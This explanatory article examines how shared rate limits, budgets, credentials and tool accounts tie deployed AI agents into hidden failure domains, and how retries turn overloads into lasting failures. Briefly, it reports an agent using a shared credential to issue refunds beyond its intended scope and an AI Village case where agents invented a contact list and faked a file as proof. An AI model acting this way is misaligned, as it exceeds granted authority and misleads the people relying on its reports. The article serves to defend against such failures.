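# Shared credentials, budgets, rate limits and tool accounts as hidden links between deployed AI agents

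## How a shared pool connects agents that never communicate

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action until it finishes the task or something stops it. A company might have one agent answering customers, another fixing software and a third tidying a database. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs, whether or not they work together.

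The agents in a fleet tend to share resources. They call a model provider through one account, spend from one budget, and log in to outside services with the same credentials (keys, passwords and access tokens). They also act through shared tool accounts, such as the company's account for email, code hosting or payments. A pool is any finite or revocable resource that several agents draw on. If one agent uses up a pool, or behaves so badly that the pool's owner closes it, the other agents lose it too, even though nobody sent them anything. This dependence through a pool is a hidden coupling, because it doesn't appear in any message, workflow or diagram. The agents that stop or degrade together when a pool fails form a failure domain.

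Shared pools may be the main links between agents in many fleets. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, and found that few connect their agents on purpose. Coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a job were one exception. The framework calls indirect links "substrate coupling", and one of its cases is very close to a pool failure. A team of agents gets a fixed amount of credit each day for calls to an outside service. No agent gains by holding back, so the credit runs out well before the daily reset and every agent stalls, including those that used little. In that case the whole team overuses the credit, but one faulty agent can be enough to exhaust a shared pool.

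### One faulty agent among 40

Suppose a company has 40 agents, of which 15 deal with customers, 20 write code and 5 do background work. Each reads 30,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes) a minute during working hours. A month has 10,560 working minutes (22 days of eight hours), so together the agents read about 12.7 billion tokens. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, this costs $38,016 against a monthly budget of $60,000.

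The provider also sets a rate limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute for the whole account. It refuses requests above the limit, usually with an HTTP 429 error. The fleet ordinarily requests 1,200,000 tokens a minute, or 60% of the limit, and both pools appear to have room to spare.

Providers often enforce such a limit with a token bucket, an allowance of text tokens that refills continuously at a fixed rate until it reaches its capacity. If a bucket with capacity *C* and refill rate *r* holds *L* tokens now, then after *t* seconds without requests it holds the smaller of *C* and *L* + *rt*. A request for *n* tokens succeeds only if the bucket holds at least *n* at that moment, and the level then falls by *n*. At 2,000,000 tokens a minute, the bucket gains about 33,300 a second. The healthy fleet uses 20,000 a second, so the bucket stays close to full.

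Now one background agent develops a fault. Perhaps it keeps rereading the same enormous file. Its use jumps to 1,000,000 tokens a minute.

| Tokens per minute | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 39 healthy agents | 1,170,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Faulty background agent | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total demand | 1,200,000 | 2,170,000 |
| Limit | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Demand above the limit | none | 170,000 (7.8%) |

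Refusals may not start at once. If the bucket can hold a full minute's allowance, the extra 170,000 tokens a minute take nearly 12 minutes to drain it; a smaller bucket empties sooner. After that the provider refuses about 8% of demand, and because the bucket doesn't track which agent caused the shortage, the refusals fall on all 40 agents. If they fall in proportion to demand, the 39 healthy agents lose about 92,000 tokens a minute between them. The faulty one still gets about 922,000, which is 46% of everything the provider serves. The real split would be less even, because a long request needs a fuller bucket than a short one. Agents that send long inputs would probably fare worse than average.

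An 8% refusal rate can disrupt most tasks because agents make many calls per task. If a task took 20 calls, each with an independent 7.8% chance of refusal, about 80% of tasks would have at least one call refused. This calculation also assumes that failed requests are not resent. Client software usually does resend them, which adds demand to a pool that is already short.

### Pools that run out, close or let the wrong agent act

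The fault above happened because a pool ran out. Budgets can run out too, if the company has set a spend cap (a ceiling on cost that makes further requests fail) rather than just an alert. The main difference is that a rate limit refills within seconds of demand falling, while an exhausted budget stays empty until the next month begins or someone raises the cap.

Agents can also lose access to a shared pool before they use it up, because a security team revokes a credential or a provider suspends an account. If all 40 agents call the model with one key and someone revokes that key, the provider refuses every call, whether the fleet was using 1% of its limit or 60%.

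Misuse differs from the other cases because at first no request fails and no supply runs low. Suppose the customer-facing agents may issue refunds, and a background agent that sorts payment records uses the same credential. The background agent can then issue refunds too, using authority that the company meant for the customer-facing agents. The security organisation OWASP includes this kind of misuse in its ten main risks for agents, under "identity and privilege abuse". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, gives the example of leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

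An unauthorised agent can misuse a shared credential without asking another agent for anything. In the better-known "confused deputy" problem, an agent without permission asks one with permission to do something, and the second agent complies, so there is a request that a log can record. Reid and colleagues warn that when several parties act through one service account, investigators may be unable to trace an action back to whoever is accountable for it. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner.

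An agent usually belongs to several failure domains at once, one for each pool it uses. The rate limit in the example puts all 40 agents in one failure domain. If the 20 coding agents also share a code-hosting account, losing that account stops those 20 but leaves the 15 customer-facing agents working. Grouping agents by department does not reliably show which ones will fail together.

### Cascades that travel in messages

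Research on failures that spread between agents has mostly studied a different route, in which one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The other agents do their jobs sensibly but rely on the wrong figure. The purchasing agent places rush orders for materials, then the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states.

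Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, turn this kind of cascade into a model that borrows from the mathematics of contagion. They draw the agents as points in a graph, with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* only where *j*'s output enters the text that *i* works from. Let *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted a given false claim by round *t*. Then

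*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)) *f<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)

Here *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the claim, through checking or forgetting, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that at least one upstream agent passes it to agent *i*. Each upstream agent that holds the claim passes it on with probability *β* per round, so *f<sub>i</sub>* equals 1 minus the product of (1 − *β s<sub>j</sub>*) over all agents *j* with an arrow into *i*. A small error initially grows if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the graph, measures how strongly its arrows feed back into one another.

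The model's predictions closely matched the experimental results. The planted error reached every agent in a layout with one central hub, and about 82% of agents in a layered layout with some sideways links. Xie and colleagues propose a defence in the message layer that traces claims and intervenes in their spread. It kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

This model predicts no cascade among the 40 agents, even though 39 healthy ones are losing requests. None of the agents reads another's output, so the graph has no arrows, and *ρ* and every *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero. In the model, an error can only fade away where it began. The model works for the purpose Xie and colleagues built it for, but representing a pool failure requires a graph that includes the pools as separate nodes.

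A wrong forecast spreads one handoff at a time, and a check at any handoff might catch it. An exhausted rate limit affects the whole failure domain at roughly the same time, and controls that inspect outputs can't catch it because any answers the customer-facing agents still produce are as good as before.

However, a shared resource can also carry a message cascade, so an organisation cannot tell which kind of failure it has from the absence of messages alone. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework describes an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list. The file system never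 ran out, and nobody withdrew it or exceeded their authority. The file spread a false belief, and tracing it to its source would have helped, whereas such tracing would not help with an empty token bucket.

### What OWASP means by a cascading failure

Many security teams will start from the OWASP (2025) list, which was developed with more than 100 experts. Its eighth entry, ASI08, is "Cascading Failures". According to the trade publication SC Media, OWASP describes these as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact, with symptoms such as rapid propagation, feedback loops and spread from one tenant of a shared system to another. That description could include failures that spread through a shared pool. OWASP's launch post summarises the entry in one line as false signals passing through automated pipelines, which fits messages better than pools.

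People who apply ASI08 have read it both ways. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 disclosed events, uses the label for a fault that spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet, and an exhausted rate limit would qualify. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on an open-source agent, counts runaway loops and resource overload as forms of cascade. But *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns ASI08 into a narrower audit rule. The rule starts from a link through which one agent influences another, and it confirms a cascade only if the same faulty meaning appears beyond the first agent. An auditor who ran that rule on the 40 agents would report no cascading failure. Teams that tick off ASI08 therefore need to know which reading their tools use.

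### Why the link stays hidden

Every agent in the example passes its tests. A healthy agent uses 1.5% of the limit. Even the faulty one, tested alone at 1,000,000 tokens a minute, uses only half the limit, so none of its requests are refused. In the live fleet, it could reach 830,000 tokens a minute, nearly 28 times its normal rate, before the other agents were affected. Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were referring to agents that interact, but the principle also applies to agents that never have.

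Security testing is unlikely to fill the gap if it only looks for attackers. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers every test case. The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker, and the background agent's fault would be another such failure.

The team that builds a customer-service agent draws a diagram of its own tools and data. The provider account probably belongs to whoever pays the bill, and the credentials to a security team, so no team's diagram of the agents shows the shared pools. The 2025 report describes departments that independently deploy agents into one environment, where the agents share limited resources, and says that many real deployments look like this. Mapping the flow of information between agents, one of the controls in the 2026 framework, would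 not reveal these links, because it would show 40 unconnected agents.

When the pool runs out, the customer-service team sees 429 errors even though its own agents are using the same amount as last week, so it will reasonably blame the provider. The team behind the background agent may see nothing wrong, because its agent still gets 92% of what it requests. A count of tokens per agent would quickly identify the cause, but if all 40 agents use the same key, the provider's usage figures show only a single customer whose demand has gone up.

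## Listing what the agents share

A fleet's inventory should have one row for each pool. To compile it, someone goes through every agent's configuration and writes down each credential, outside service and network route that the agent uses. They then check the owners' documentation to see which of those entries lead to the same pool. Each row records five facts:

1. which agents draw on the pool
2. the level at which its owner enforces the limit, such as a key, a project, an organisation or a network address
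3. what the agents receive when they reach the limit
4. how long recovery takes
5. who can raise the limit or restore access

The second fact determines which agents belong to the failure domain, and it is easy to get wrong. The fifth works best as a person's name, because an engineer who sees the errors at night may not have permission to change the company's billing settings.

### Anthropic's limits

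According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company applies its limits to the whole organisation, meaning the customer's account with all its users and API keys (the keys software uses to identify itself to a provider). Requests, input tokens and output tokens each have their own limit per minute, and Anthropic refuses further requests when the organisation reaches any one of them.

Most models have separate rate limits, but some versions share one. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share a single limit, while Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. A team that moves half its agents from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 to avoid hitting the limit therefore gets no extra capacity. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* describes an interface that lists which models count against each limit. Anthropic sometimes moves a model between groups, so teams need to check the list regularly.

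By default, input that the provider reads from its cache (text kept from an earlier request) doesn't count towards the input limit. With a limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute and 80% of input coming from the cache, a fleet could process 10,000,000 input tokens a minute. The running example assumes no caching. If the faulty agent reread its file from the cache, it would use little of the rate limit but would still add to the bill, at a reduced price. The example also simplifies the limit, since a customer spending $60,000 a month with Anthropic would need at least the Scale tier, where the standard limit for most models is 10,000,000 tokens a minute.

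Anthropic can refuse requests below the rate limit too, if demand grows too quickly. A ramp limit caps how fast an organisation's token use on one model may rise. It equals the highest use in any recent minute plus a fixed step, but it never goes above the rate limit or below a starting amount. If *P* is the recent peak, *s* the step, *F* the starting amount and *L* the rate limit, then

ramp limit = min(*L*, max(*F*, *P* + *s*))

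Suppose the step is 200,000 tokens and the starting amount is low enough to ignore. (Anthropic varies both by model.) The fleet's recent peak is 1,200,000, so when the fault pushes demand to 2,170,000, the ramp limit stands at 1,400,000. Refusals would start at once, at about 35% of demand in the first minute, 26% in the second, 17% in the third and 8% from the fourth onwards. Without the ramp limit, a full token bucket would have delayed the first refusal by nearly 12 minutes. The ramp limit can also slow a fleet that restarts after an outage.

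Spending is also capped, and the error depends on who set the cap. Anthropic's standard tiers have monthly caps of $500 on Start, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. An organisation that reaches its tier's cap gets 429 errors until the next month unless it obtains a higher one. Retrying can't succeed, and these errors never include a `retry-after` header, which tells a client how many seconds to wait. If the organisation set a lower limit itself, it normally gets a 400 error instead. That code usually means a request was malformed, so a team could easily look for a bug in its own code when the cause is a limit set by the finance department.

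### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI sets rate limits for the organisation and for each project within it, and some families of models share a limit. According to its current guide, failed requests count towards the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request uses up capacity that the others need. Anthropic's rate-limit page has no equivalent statement.

The two companies also count output differently. OpenAI counts a request as its estimated length or the maximum output the agent requested, whichever is larger. An agent that sends 2,000 tokens with an output limit of 50,000 therefore takes 50,000 from the pool, even if the answer is one line long. Anthropic counts only the output the model produces.

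OpenAI also restricts rapid growth in usage. It advises customers who have reached 1,000,000 input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and the jump in the example is 81%. The threshold varies with the model and traffic. Some OpenAI endpoints used to return a 503 error when usage grew too fast and now return 429, so older software may misread the error.

For budgets, OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both alerts and hard limits, which are spending caps that the customer sets. Enforcing a hard limit takes a little time, so spending can slightly exceed it. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists a separate error code for each kind of limit. Software that checks only for the 429 status can't distinguish a shortage that will pass in seconds from one that may last for weeks.

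| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many requests or tokens a minute | 429, often with `retry-after` | 429, often with `Retry-After` | Yes, usually within a minute |
| Demand grew too fast | 429, `ramp_limit_exceeded` | 429, `slow_down` | Yes, if demand falls and then rises gradually |
| Monthly ceiling set by the provider | 429, `enforced_spend_limit_reached` | 429, `organization_usage_limit_exceeded` | Not before the month ends; ask for a higher ceiling |
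| Monthly ceiling set by the customer | 400, `invalid_request_error` | 429, with a code naming the organisation, project or key | Not before the month ends; raise or remove it |
| Payment problem or no credit | 402, `billing_error` | 429, `credit_balance_exhausted` | No |
| Invalid or revoked key | 401 | 401 | No |

### Separate keys under one limit

At Anthropic or OpenAI, agents with separate API keys still share the organisation's rate limit. Overlooking this is probably the most common mistake. If the company gave each of its 40 agents its own key, a diagram would show 40 independent connections, but the faulty agent would cause the same refusals as before.

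A developer asked this question on OpenAI's forum, in *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, and was told that default limits belong to the organisation. The sample error message named the project and organisation whose limit had run out. OpenAI's *Error codes* tells customers who get 429 errors to check what the rest of their team is using. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* says that all keys in a workspace share its rate limits.

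Separate keys are still useful because a security team can revoke one without stopping the other 39 agents, and the provider can report usage for each. OpenAI also lets customers set a monthly spend limit on a single key. But the agents share one rate limit even with separate keys.

Anthropic's workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organisation with their own members and keys, come closer to a real division, but each inherits the organisation's limit until someone sets a lower one. Suppose the company put its customer-facing, coding and background agents in three workspaces and changed nothing else. Each workspace would show a limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute, but all three would share that 2,000,000 rather than have 6,000,000 between them. Setting a lower limit on one workspace would cap its use without reserving any capacity for the others.

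The level at which rate limits apply can also depend on where the company buys the model. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, entry-level limits apply to each workspace when a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. If so, two workspaces that share a limit when the company buys directly from Anthropic might have separate limits on AWS.

The same mistake can happen with code hosting, where the limit applies to each user instead of each organisation. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* gives a standard limit of 5,000 requests an hour for each user. Requests made with any of the user's personal access tokens count towards it, as do requests from apps acting on the user's behalf. If the 20 coding agents act as one user, they have an average of 250 requests an hour each, however many access tokens the company creates. Some company-owned apps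 have a higher limit of 15,000, but their requests also count towards the user's 5,000. After such an app has made 10,000 requests, the user's personal access tokens stop working for the rest of the hour, though the app can continue.

### Pools that are easy to miss

GitHub also has secondary limits, including one of about 500 content-creating requests an hour, such as posting comments. Split evenly among 20 agents on one account, that would be 25 each. GitHub offers no way to check how much of a secondary limit remains, and it may ban software that keeps sending requests after reaching a limit.

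Web search often has its own quota, and a count of HTTP errors may not show when it runs out. According to the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search that exceeds its limit returns 200, the code for success, with the error inside the response. A monitor that counts 429s, the code for rate-limit errors, would miss this while the agents worked without search results.

Agents that share file storage can fill it slowly over months. Anthropic's *Files API* gives each organisation 1 TB and returns a 400 error when it is full. Agents also share a limit of about 500 file requests a minute. Any key with access to a workspace can reach every file in it, so agents that share storage may also share sensitive data. OpenAI's *File storage quota errors for API users* puts the quota at 2.5 TB per project. Deleting files there may not free the space immediately.

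Agents that send from the same email account share its reputation, so one careless agent can ruin it for the rest. AWS may pause an account on its email service, Amazon SES, if 10% or more of its messages bounce or if recipients complain about 0.5% or more. These rates are for the account as a whole, according to AWS's *Monitoring your Amazon SES sender reputation*. Suppose the 15 customer-facing agents send 1,500 messages in a day and 15 bounce. A background agent then sends 200 reminders to an old mailing list, and 160 of those bounce. If AWS judged the account on that day alone, the bounce rate would be 175 out of 1,700, or 10.3%. The customer-facing agents could lose the ability to send email even though only 1% of their own messages bounced. To get it back, the company would have to ask AWS for a review, according to AWS's *Reputation metrics messages*. The shared reputation may also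 extend beyond the company, because customers of the service share sending addresses, and AWS may pause one account to protect the others.

Agents can share a network address without sharing any account. GitHub allows 60 requests an hour from one address for software that hasn't logged in. Twenty coding agents behind the same office or cloud connection would get three each. An address can also work as a credential. OpenAI lets customers restrict access to approved addresses and rejects requests from any other address with a 401 error. If a network team changed the company's outgoing address without updating that list, every agent would lose access at once.

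The payment card is easy to overlook because no agent uses it directly. Mistral warns that failed invoice payments can affect access, and Anthropic has an error code, 402, for billing problems. A company that keeps a second model provider as a backup but pays both with the same card could lose access to both if the card expires.

A company may route all its agents' requests through a service called a gateway, which is also a pool. If the gateway stops, all 40 agents lose access to the model even when the provider is working normally. The gateway may also have its own credit or budgets. By default, workspace budgets at the gateway company OpenRouter count only OpenRouter credit, so a customer that uses its own provider keys through the gateway could spend far more than the budget appears to allow.

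### The inventory for the 40 agents

The table below assumes that the company buys its model directly from Anthropic, hosts code on GitHub and sends email through Amazon SES. All 40 agents use one model key and one gateway, and the company enforces its $60,000 budget as a hard limit. One background agent sends email reminders.

| Pool | Who draws on it | Level of enforcement | At the limit or on failure | Recovery | Who can raise or restore it |
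|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rate limit, 2,000,000 tokens a minute | All 40 | Organisation, by model group | 429 | Seconds after demand falls | Anthropic, on request |
| Ramp limit | All 40 | Organisation, by model | 429 | Minutes | Rises with successful use |
| Monthly budget, $60,000 | All 40 | Organisation | 400 | Next month, or when someone raises it | Company's account administrator |
| Model API key | All 40 | Key | 401 after revocation | Until every agent has a new key | Company's security team |
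| Gateway | All 40 | Gateway | Timeouts or failed connections | Until it restarts or agents bypass it | Company's platform team |
| Payment card | All 40 | Billing account | 402 | Until a payment succeeds | Company's finance team |
| GitHub user account | 20 coding | User | 403 or 429; possibly a ban | Up to an hour; unknown after a ban | Company, by changing the type of app or plan |
| Web search | 20 coding, 5 background | Organisation | 200 with an error inside | Probably seconds | Anthropic |
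| File storage, 1 TB | 15 customer-facing, 5 background | Organisation | 400 | Until someone deletes files | Company |
| Email reputation | 15 customer-facing, 1 background | Sending account | AWS pauses all sending | Until a review succeeds | AWS |

The second column gives the failure domains and shows how closely any two agents are coupled. Let *B* be a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each pool, containing 1 where the agent draws on the pool and 0 elsewhere. The entry for agents *i* and *j* in *BB*<sup>T</sup> is the number of pools they share. A customer-facing agent and a coding agent share six, and two coding agents share eight. The count gives a search quota the same weight as the only model key, so it doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do.

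### Finding sharing that nobody declared

An inventory compiled from configuration files will miss anything they omit, such as a key that someone copied into a second agent to save time. Invoices can reveal some of these cases. The company lists every key it knows about, gets the usage for each from the provider and compares the total with the bill. In the example, one agent reads 316.8 million tokens a month and costs about $950. If the bill for a key assigned to one agent is $2,850, three agents may be using it. An agent that works every day but shows no usage under its own key must be using another.

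Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* can break usage down by key and by minute, and the data usually appears within five minutes of a request. Some usage won't match any key on the list, for harmless reasons. Requests that staff make in Anthropic's web console have no key, and some sessions of its hosted agents appear under an account that Anthropic manages. OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard* explains that enterprise invoices issued since April 2026 leave out detailed API costs, so customers need to export them separately. The export needs to match the invoice's service dates in UTC and include every organisation the invoice covers. These usage and billing records won't reveal a shared network address or email reputation, because neither is billed separately.

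Response headers, the fields a service returns with each answer, give more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes two that identify the organisation and workspace behind a request, and OpenAI's *API Overview* lists one for the organisation. If the company logs these headers for every agent, it can group the agents by the account they actually use. Matching limits are much weaker evidence, since two unrelated accounts on the same tier would both show a limit of 2,000,000.

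Other headers report how much of a limit remains. GitHub's are especially easy to interpret because they include the number of requests made in the current hour. If an agent has made 40 requests and the header shows 900, something else made the other 860. On Anthropic's API, an agent with steady demand would see the remaining tokens fall by about 170,000 a minute during the fault in the example, assuming a ramp limit hadn't already held demand back. Anthropic's combined token headers report whichever limit is tightest, so a workspace limit can hide the state of the organisation's pool. A gateway might also remove the headers before they reach the agents, in which case the company has to log them there.

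The third method is to raise one agent's load on purpose and watch the others. In a live fleet, a short burst can reveal the link without exhausting the pool. Waiting for refusals would require the test agent to exceed 830,000 tokens a minute, which would harm customers. Suppose the bucket is full, with a minute's allowance, and the test agent sends 400,000 uncached tokens in a few requests, at a cost of $1.20. The bucket gains about 13,300 tokens a second more than the healthy fleet uses, so it needs 30 seconds to refill. During that time, any agent that shares the bucket and calls the model should show an unusual drop in its remaining tokens. The first burst should be much smaller, since the provider may enforce the limit over seconds, and a sudden burst can trigger a ramp limit.

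Pools without such headers, including most gateways and network connections, need a longer test. The company could raise one agent's load from 30,000 to 60,000, 120,000 and then 240,000 tokens a minute, alternating five minutes at the higher load with five at the normal one. At the last step, the whole fleet would use only 1,410,000 tokens a minute. If other agents' response times rise and fall with the test agent's load over several repetitions, those agents probably share something with it. The test should stop as soon as a customer-facing agent receives an error.

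An agent that doesn't slow down during a load test may still share a pool that the test didn't strain. A monthly budget, for instance, doesn't affect response times until it runs out. Pools that depend on an owner's goodwill are unsuitable for load tests, because a deliberate run of bounced emails or refused GitHub requests could make the company lose the account.

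## How retries turn one overload into a lasting failure

When the faulty background agent stops, demand falls back to 60% of the model's rate limit, and the other agents should recover within seconds. Some systems don't recover, because their own response to the overload keeps it going. A failure that sustains itself after its trigger has passed is called a metastable failure. It is also called a retry storm if clients sustain the overload by resending requests that failed or timed out.

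*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a failure develops. The system starts in a vulnerable state, where it can handle its normal load but has too little spare capacity to absorb a large disturbance. A trigger then temporarily overloads it. A feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps the load above capacity after the trigger has gone.

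Companies often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. In one of the paper's examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

The servers may look productive throughout the failure. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker describes a queue so long that clients give up before their answers arrive. The servers still complete requests at full speed, so a dashboard that counted completed requests would show nothing wrong, even though nobody is waiting for the results.

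### A survey of 22 outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, which continue after the temporary trigger has ended. They found 21 probable cases, and one more from inside Twitter brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade were metastable.

These failures most often lasted 4 to 10 hours (35% of cases with a reported duration). The shortest lasted about ten minutes and the longest, at IBM, more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The paper's text lists 11 such incidents, and its table marks a twelfth.

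The survey can't show how common metastable failures are among all outages, since companies mostly publish reports on severe ones. Some reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. They looked for retries as one sign of a metastable failure, which may have raised the share of these failures they attributed to retries. None of the listed incidents involved AI agents.

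An experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence that retries can sustain an overload. The researchers ran a database on three servers at about 6,200 requests a second, with a client that retried up to four times if it got no answer within three seconds. They cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds, then restored it and watched what happened.

| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Load | Result |
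|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Never recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second while successful ones fell by roughly 90%, to 600 a second. One extra second of disruption was enough to cause the failure, so a team can't conclude from one harmless overload that the next will be harmless.

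Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which a metastable failure can't happen. If the overload doesn't also reduce capacity, this threshold is capacity divided by *w*, the most that retries can multiply the work. With two attempts per request, the 40 agents would have to stay below 1,000,000 tokens a minute, and with three, below about 667,000. The agents normally use 1,200,000, so a single retry per request is enough to make the fleet vulnerable. This assumes every attempt uses up capacity, which isn't true of every rate limit.

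Brooker points out that extra retries lower the error rate on ordinary days, because they hide brief faults, but can turn a small outage into a retry storm. A team that watches only its daily error rate may therefore make the fleet more vulnerable by adding retries, without noticing.

### A retry storm, step by step

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retry storm with one server and one client program. In each time step, 30 new requests arrive and the server can answer 35. The client resends any unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The server takes requests in order of arrival and spends as much effort on a resent copy as on the original.

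Without retries, spare capacity of five requests a step would clear a backlog of 100 in 20 steps. With retries, a long enough queue keeps growing instead. A request that joins a queue of *Q* waits about *Q*/35 steps, so the wait exceeds four steps when *Q* is more than 35 × 4 = 140. The client then sends every request at least twice. This raises the load to 60 a step against a capacity of 35, so the queue grows by 25 a step even though new demand is back to normal. Beyond 280, the client sends each request at least three times, and the load reaches 90 a step.

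Suppose a surge raises new requests to 90 a step, starting from an empty queue. Working through the rules by hand gives these queue lengths:

| End of step | Surge lasts two steps | Surge lasts three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 105 | 165 |
| 6 | 95 | 155 |
| 7 | 90 | 210 |
| 8 | 85 | 235 |
| 10 | 75 | 285 |

After the shorter surge, the queue is empty by about step 25. After the longer one, it shrinks for a few steps until the first large batch of copies arrives in step 7, and then it grows without end. Someone who checked at step 6 would think the system was recovering. The threshold of 140 is approximate because a queue just above it may shrink before the copies arrive.

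The paper's simulation shows the same two outcomes. After a "safe" surge, service dipped briefly and recovered. After an "unsafe" one, the number of unanswered requests kept growing and useful output collapsed. The paper also maps how the system moves from many starting points, with the queue capped at 500, and finds that it tends either to empty or to fill up. A lower cutoff, (35 − 30) × 4 = 20 unanswered requests, defines when the client has settled down, and a system above it can still recover.

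*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), by Amazon engineers and academic researchers, supports the rule of capacity multiplied by timeout. It models a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. Multiplying 10 requests a second by the five-second timeout puts the danger point at a queue of about 50 requests. The paper's probability model puts it at about 40, with at least 30 more requests waiting to be resent.

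They then simulated a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second. When the queue could hold 150 requests, waits grew past the timeout, and the server was still stuck when the simulation ended, 30 minutes after the surge. It recovered when the queue could hold only 35, because no accepted request waited much longer than 3.5 seconds.

### Parts that settle alone but not together

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is a symptom of metastable failure, and that the cause is a cycle in which each part's attempt to recover disturbs another part. The server processes requests to shorten its queue, while the client resends unanswered requests to clear its list of them. Either would succeed if the other were working normally. But the resent copies lengthen the queue, and the client's list doesn't get any shorter while the server is busy answering copies of requests it has already answered.

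They call this cycle a metastable fault and prove that, under their model's assumptions, no metastable failure can occur without one. The cycle alone isn't enough to cause a failure, because the order and timing of the work decide whether it takes hold. In the retry-storm example, the failure disappears without any added capacity if the server answers original requests before retries, or if the client waits longer after each failed attempt.

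The paper's second case is an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program had to keep enough servers running. When some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their regular check-ins. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke others. Servers went to sleep faster than they woke, so the remaining ones became overloaded too, and the number running kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines were available again.

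A program that supervises agents could cause the same cycle. If it restarts any agent that has been silent for five minutes, it will restart agents that are only waiting for the shared rate limit. Each one then rereads its instructions and files, which adds to the demand on that limit.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model in which an overload can persist even after new requests stop. A server handles three requests a round, and up to three copies arrive whenever more than four requests are waiting. After a spike of ten requests, the queue settles at seven and stays there, because three copies replace the three requests the server completes each round. This model doesn't track which request a copy belongs to, so it never stops making copies. The 2026 model does track this, and its queue drains once new requests stop. Real clients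 are usually closer to the 2026 model, since they stop resending when they get an answer.

### How agents multiply retries

An agent's requests usually pass through several layers of software, and each may have its own retry rule. Suppose the library that contacts the model provider makes up to three attempts, the agent's main loop calls the library up to three times, and a task scheduler runs the loop up to three times. One request can then go out 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. At 30,000 tokens each, the attempts total 810,000 tokens.

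Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, found a milder case in his own harness, the program around a model that sends its requests and runs its tools. It makes three attempts in each of six rounds, or up to 18 in all. He recommends that only one layer retry any given failure, and reports that his harness breaks this rule. This is a single example, but the problem was present even though Joshi was looking for such problems.

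The full multiplication happens only when nearly everything fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, a request with up to *m* attempts needs on average

(1 − *p*<sup>*m*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)

With 27 attempts allowed, the average number of attempts per request is 1.08 at the running example's 7.8% refusal rate, 2 at a 50% rate and 9.4 at 90%. It reaches 27 only when every attempt fails. Stacked retries therefore add little load on an ordinary day but a heavy load during an outage.

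*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) tested retries in a simulated chain of five services, each with up to three retries. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, a worst-case formula predicted 10.3 times the normal load. In the simulation, load rose to only 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues turned requests away. Even so, the share of requests that succeeded fell from 55.4% without retries to 41.5% with them. Retries took queue places from new requests, and many of them had little chance of succeeding.

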